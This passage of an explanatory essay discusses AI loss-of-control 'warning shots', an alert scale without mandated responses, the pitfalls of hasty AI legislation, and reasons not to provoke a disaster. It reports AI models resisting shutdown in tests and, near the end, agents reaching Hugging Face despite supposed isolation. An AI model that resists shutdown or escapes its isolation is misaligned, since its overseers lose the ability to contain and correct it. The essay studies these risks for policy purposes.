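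They take no position on the current level, but they write that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products, which seems to rule out anything below Level 2.

The scale's most important gap is that it specifies no response. It is described as setting clear thresholds for escalation, but no level obliges a company to stop a training run or a government to do anything. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* addresses this gap by arguing for comprehensive emergency protocols. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) combines an analysis of different degrees of loss of control with practical tools for policymakers. Under a useful agreement, an independent body would declare the level, and each level would trigger a specific duty.

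Experience with other alert systems supports this. The United States rated the terrorism threat on a five-colour scale from 2002 until the government scrapped it in 2011. The rating never fell below yellow, the middle colour, and critics complained that the scale gave ordinary people little idea of what to do.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge three limits to their approach. AI could escape control in ways nobody has listed, a system might already be in wide use by the time it reached Level 4, and it could act faster than people can respond. All three are reasons to attach duties to the lower levels, when there is still time to carry them out.

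### Rules written in haste

Alarm can also produce bad law. Commenters on lc's post worried that Congress would write rules based on what made sense to legislators, and might accidentally outlaw useful safety research or push developers towards more dangerous methods. One expected researchers to stop thinking about the ethics of their work once a law existed, because they would assume that anything legal was acceptable.

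Rules may also restrain the wrong people. One commenter noted that nuclear regulation had fallen on power stations while weapons programmes largely escaped it. The equivalent for AI would be to stop the public from buying powerful chips but let the large laboratories carry on. Strict rules in one country could also push the work abroad or into secrecy. If the most careful developers obeyed and the least careful did not, powerful AI might arrive later and be less safe.

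A hasty bill can miss its target even when everyone acts in good faith. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not have covered the breach that prompted it. But waiting is also risky. Within weeks, the Senate lost its chance to pass a safety bill before the 2026 elections.

The Montreal Protocol offers one solution. Negotiators began with limits that governments would accept and built in a procedure for tightening them as the science improved. An AI law could similarly start with duties to report incidents and allow independent tests, then let a regulator add stricter requirements. This works only if the regulator survives the next change of government. It would also be of little use against a sudden danger, because only the early, weak version of the law would be in force.

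Writing proposals beforehand gives people time to find such faults, but drafters have to guess what will happen. A law designed for a rogue commercial product may not suit a failure inside a laboratory, an attack by a foreign state or something nobody has thought of.

### Why advocates say nobody should provoke a warning shot

If a small disaster could prevent a larger one, someone might be tempted to cause it. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, has said that he hoped for a warning shot within the year, and for something bad that was undeniably AI's fault. Hoping for harm is very different from causing it, but several people who write about preparing for warning shots say that nobody should try to cause one.

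The obvious reason not to hope for a warning shot is that people could be hurt or killed. The campaigner for a pause calls it callous even to hope for one, since the purpose of her work is to prevent disasters. Others argue that a researcher who held back a safety measure because small catastrophes might be useful would be allowing certain harm for a speculative benefit.

The benefit of provoking an accident as a warning shot is speculative. A commenter on lc's post thought a warning shot could plausibly delay powerful AI or speed it up, for instance by convincing governments that AI was important enough to require more investment. The history of Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 supports the second possibility. Anyone who provoked an accident would be responsible for the harm but unable to control the response.

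People who staged a warning shot would also probably be found out. Investigators would look for a culprit, and the public could then blame a person or a movement instead of the technology. Later warnings, including accurate ones, would be easier to dismiss as staged.

None of this rules out demonstrations that hurt nobody. Researchers can test whether a model resists shutdown in an isolated system, and legislators can try a model without safeguards in a closed briefing, as long as someone first checks the isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though the company believed they were isolated.
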